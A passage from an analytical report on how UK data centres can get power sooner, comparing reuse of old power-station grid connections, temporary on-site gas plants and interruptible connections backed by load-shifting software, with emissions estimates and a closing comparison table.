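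An unbuilt battery project may have more to offer a data centre than a closed power station, because the battery's grid agreement already includes import capacity. The power station's owner may have given up even its export agreement when the station closed. The developer of the Equinix site north of London had no suitable connection of its own, so it worked with a group that held one for a battery and switched that connection to a data centre.

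Drax's main advantage is that it never stopped generating, so its connection agreement remained in force and its staff still maintain high-voltage equipment. At a station that closed ten years ago, the owner may have sold or scrapped the transformers, but the neighbouring substation usually belongs to the transmission owner and stays in use. Page, in *Power, Land and AI*, an article for the power company RWE, points out that transformers there can supply a data centre directly. One surviving transformer would still not be enough, because a data centre needs two supply routes.

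Other companies may already have claimed the spare grid capacity at a former power station. National Grid is extending the substation beside the former Didcot A coal station in Oxfordshire to connect data centres and 650 MW of batteries. A developer arriving later would have to plan around those projects, however much power the coal station once exported.

RWE has shown that the approach can work commercially by developing a data-centre project at a former power station and selling it to a hyperscaler with land, planning consent and a grid connection. The buyer plans four buildings. Supplying a data centre directly from a working power station, as Drax proposes for its later phases, is much rarer. Page counts "less than a handful" of such schemes in the UK and attributes their rarity to the complexity of complying with the rules.

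New substations may also reduce the advantage of old sites. Woollacott (2026), in *National Grid plans massive new substation to support Teesside data center plans*, reports that National Grid expects to open the Dorman Point substation by the end of 2029 with an initial capacity of 1,440 megavolt-amperes, enough for roughly 1,400 MW. If both projects keep to schedule, Drax's existing equipment will give Phase 1 a lead of less than two years over data centres at a new substation with 14 times the capacity.

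These old sites would contribute little to the 6 GW that the government wants by 2030. Phase 1 at Drax would add 100 MW. Wilton could add 240 MW, but only if its whole connection could be used to import power and existing customers needed none of it. The first phase at Cambois would add about 144 MW if all five phases were the same size. Together they would provide 484 MW, or 8% of the goal, though the Wilton figure is probably too high. Without Cambois, which needs new substation equipment, the total would be 340 MW. Cottam would open too late to count towards the goal, and Page gives no capacity for the RWE site.

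### Gas until the grid arrives

A developer with no old power station nearby can install gas engines or turbines beside the data centre and run on them until the grid connection is ready. Pipeline Technology Journal's *U.K. Data Center Developers Eye National Gas Pipelines to Power Projects* explains that the gas plant would then become the backup supply, replacing some of the diesel generators the site would otherwise need.

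Gas connections appeal to data-centre developers because they are quick to get. *Pipe dream* (Anthony at GridteamAI, 2026) cites an estimate by Future Energy Networks, the gas networks' trade body, that a new connection typically takes six months to two years. The same body counted 113 enquiries from data-centre developers across 2024 and 2025 (Milburn, 2026, *UK gas network connection requests rise among data centre developers*). Enquiries roughly tripled between the two years, which implies about 28 in 2024 and 85 in 2025. By April 2026 the gas networks were handling 46 applications and had secured connections for seven data centres.

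Despite this interest, PoliticsHome reported earlier in 2026 that the research group Global Energy Monitor knew of no UK data centre that used a gas-fired plant as its main source of power. In Ireland, however, Pure DC, the company with the delayed London project, switched on a data centre outside Dublin in March 2026 that runs independently of the grid, according to Digiworld's *Data centres and the challenge of access to affordable and sustainable power*.

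Curtis Hall Ltd's proposal in Cardiff shows how the temporary version might work in Britain. The company wants to build a campus of up to 150 MW on a park-and-ride site and, if the grid connection is late, run a gas plant there for up to five years. EconoTimes' *Cardiff Data Center Plan Puts Grid Delays and Hospital Access in Focus* (2026) found that the planning documents give the plant's capacity as 47 MW in two places and 49.9 MW in another. DCD's *Curtis Hall proposes temporary 49.9MW gas power plant* notes that the higher figure is just below the level that requires the Welsh government's approval, although Welsh ministers are considering the wider project anyway. Either figure is about a third of what the full campus would use, so the gas plant would let Curtis Hall open part of the site before the grid connection is ready.

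Larger gas plants take longer to get approved. *Request Document SDC M40 Campus Section 35 Direction* concerns a data centre whose on-site energy centre is big enough to count by itself as nationally significant infrastructure. The developer asked the government to let a single development consent order cover both. Such orders usually take more than a year to obtain, which uses up much of the time that gas is supposed to save.

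Gas also produces far more carbon dioxide than the future grid should. Burning it releases about 0.18 tonnes per MWh of fuel. An engine or turbine small enough to fit on a data-centre site might turn 40% to 50% of that energy into electricity, so each MWh of electricity would produce 0.37 to 0.46 tonnes. A 100 MW data centre running at full power all year would emit roughly 320,000 to 400,000 tonnes. Carbon Brief's *CO2 from UK data centres could be ‘hundreds of times’ higher* gives the government's aim for the grid in 2030 as 50 grams per kilowatt-hour. If the grid met that aim, the same data centre would account for 44,000 tonnes.

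A few large sites could therefore affect the national target. GridteamAI calculates that the gas for the seven secured connections could generate 6 to 8 TWh a year. That is at least a third of the gas-fired electricity in one of NESO's two pathways to clean power in 2030. The real amount could be much lower, because some of the connections may be for backup and some of the data centres may never open.

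*The Ecologist* reported that developers near Slough and in Buckinghamshire and Bedfordshire are also looking at on-site turbines. A government spokesperson told Alexander that there would be exceptions to the use of clean power "only in extremely limited circumstances", so developers cannot assume that ministers will support even a temporary gas plant. Gas is not always a firm supply either. Ireland's regulator is considering a cheaper tariff for data centres that let the gas network cut them off at busy times, and the Irish politician Paul Murphy warned that these data centres would switch to diesel, which is more polluting.

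### Using less power at busy times

An interruptible connection suits a network that has enough capacity for a new data centre except on a few cold evenings. On those evenings, the data centre's operator can make up the shortfall with batteries or generators, or do less computing.

National Grid and its partners tested the last option in London in December 2025. They used software from the American company Emerald AI to control 96 Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chips at a data centre run by Nebius, a cloud-computing company. Over five days they sent the site more than 200 simulated requests to change its power use. National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology* reports that the chips met the requested level every time, with cuts of up to 40%, while critical work continued normally. In a simulated emergency, the site shed 30% of its load in about 30 seconds. Other requests lasted up to 10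 hours.

The software slows or pauses less urgent jobs, such as training runs, and protects those that customers need immediately. An earlier test in Phoenix, Arizona, produced a smaller cut in power use on more chips. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a research review, records a 25% reduction on 256 chips for three hours. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (2025), which describes the Phoenix test, argues that software is easier to adopt than batteries or new hardware because it runs on existing computers.

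These results are encouraging, but they come from very small systems. The 46,000 chips estimated earlier for a 100 MW site at Drax would be about 480 times as many as in the London trial. National Grid did not say in its announcement how much the less urgent work slowed down. Its investment arm and Nvidia's both have stakes in Emerald AI, so both companies have a financial interest in the results. Aurora, an Nvidia data centre of nearly 100 MW in Virginia, is due to use the same approach and will be a better test.

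Suppose the network could fully supply a 100 MW data centre for all but 100 hours a year, when it could provide only 50 MW. Software that cut the load by 30% during those hours would leave a gap of 20 MW. Covering that gap for a four-hour evening would take 80 MWh of batteries, compared with 200 MWh if the computers kept running at full power. The site would give up 3,000 MWh of computing a year, about 0.3% of its annual use. If it had £1.4bn of hardware that lost its value over five years, the unused share would be worth about £1m a year, which an operator would gladly give up to open a year or two earlier.

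If a shortage lasted for days, as in a long spell of cold, still weather, batteries would run down and the operator would have to use generators or turn off more of its computers, which some customers could not accept. National Grid suggests that flexible data centres could return more than 2 GW of the 6 GW planned for 2030 to the system, which would require average cuts of about a third. That seems optimistic, because many data centres run websites, payments and other services that cannot wait.

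Backup batteries can also provide flexibility. The review lists a project in Ireland in which Microsoft and its partners use a data centre's batteries to help balance the grid while keeping them available for power cuts. Such batteries are usually sized to supply power for minutes, so they can help with sudden disturbances but not with a shortage lasting a whole evening.

National Grid and its partners plan to share their data with regulators, who could use it to decide which flexible data centres qualify for faster connections. Until Ofgem settles those rules, a successful trial does not give a developer the right to connect early.

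The software could suit Phase 1 at Drax, because Emerald AI is adding it to Nvidia's DSX design, which Radiant plans to follow. Drax's *Low emission energy reshapes Britain’s grid* summarises a report by Imperial College London academics that recommends putting flexible demand near strong grid connections. Drax commissioned the report and would benefit from that advice, but the reasoning is sound, because sites with strong connections should face fewer interruptions.

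### Comparing the routes

Once the rules for interruptible connections are in place, they look like the best choice for a developer whose customers can delay some of their work. Gas may be quicker where the local network has no spare capacity at any time of year, but it produces much higher emissions and needs another set of approvals. An old power station is most useful when it still has import capacity, and a developer could combine it with either of the other options.

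| Route | Speed | Reliability of supply | Cost | Emissions | Main approvals needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drax Phase 1 | Target of early 2028; late 2028 or early 2029 is more realistic for the full 100 MW | High if the import right is firm, which Drax has not confirmed | £2.5bn including chips; existing transformers should save money | Same as other grid users | Planning permission, network approvals and probably a permit for backup generators |
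| Other old power-station sites | Around 2029 at Cambois; early 2030s at Cottam | High with two firm connections | Depends on how much new substation equipment the site needs | Same as other grid users | Planning permission and usually a new or changed connection agreement |
| Gas until the grid arrives | Six months to two years for the gas connection, plus approvals and construction | Good with spare engines and a firm gas supply | A small power station and its fuel, as well as the later grid connection | 0.37 to 0.46 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh | Planning permission, an environmental permit and agreements with both networks |
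| Interruptible connection | Potentially as soon as the site's own link is ready | Full power for most of the year, with cuts at busy times | Low for software; higher with large batteries | Same as other grid users, plus any backup generation | Planning permission and a connection agreement under rules that Ofgem is still developing |
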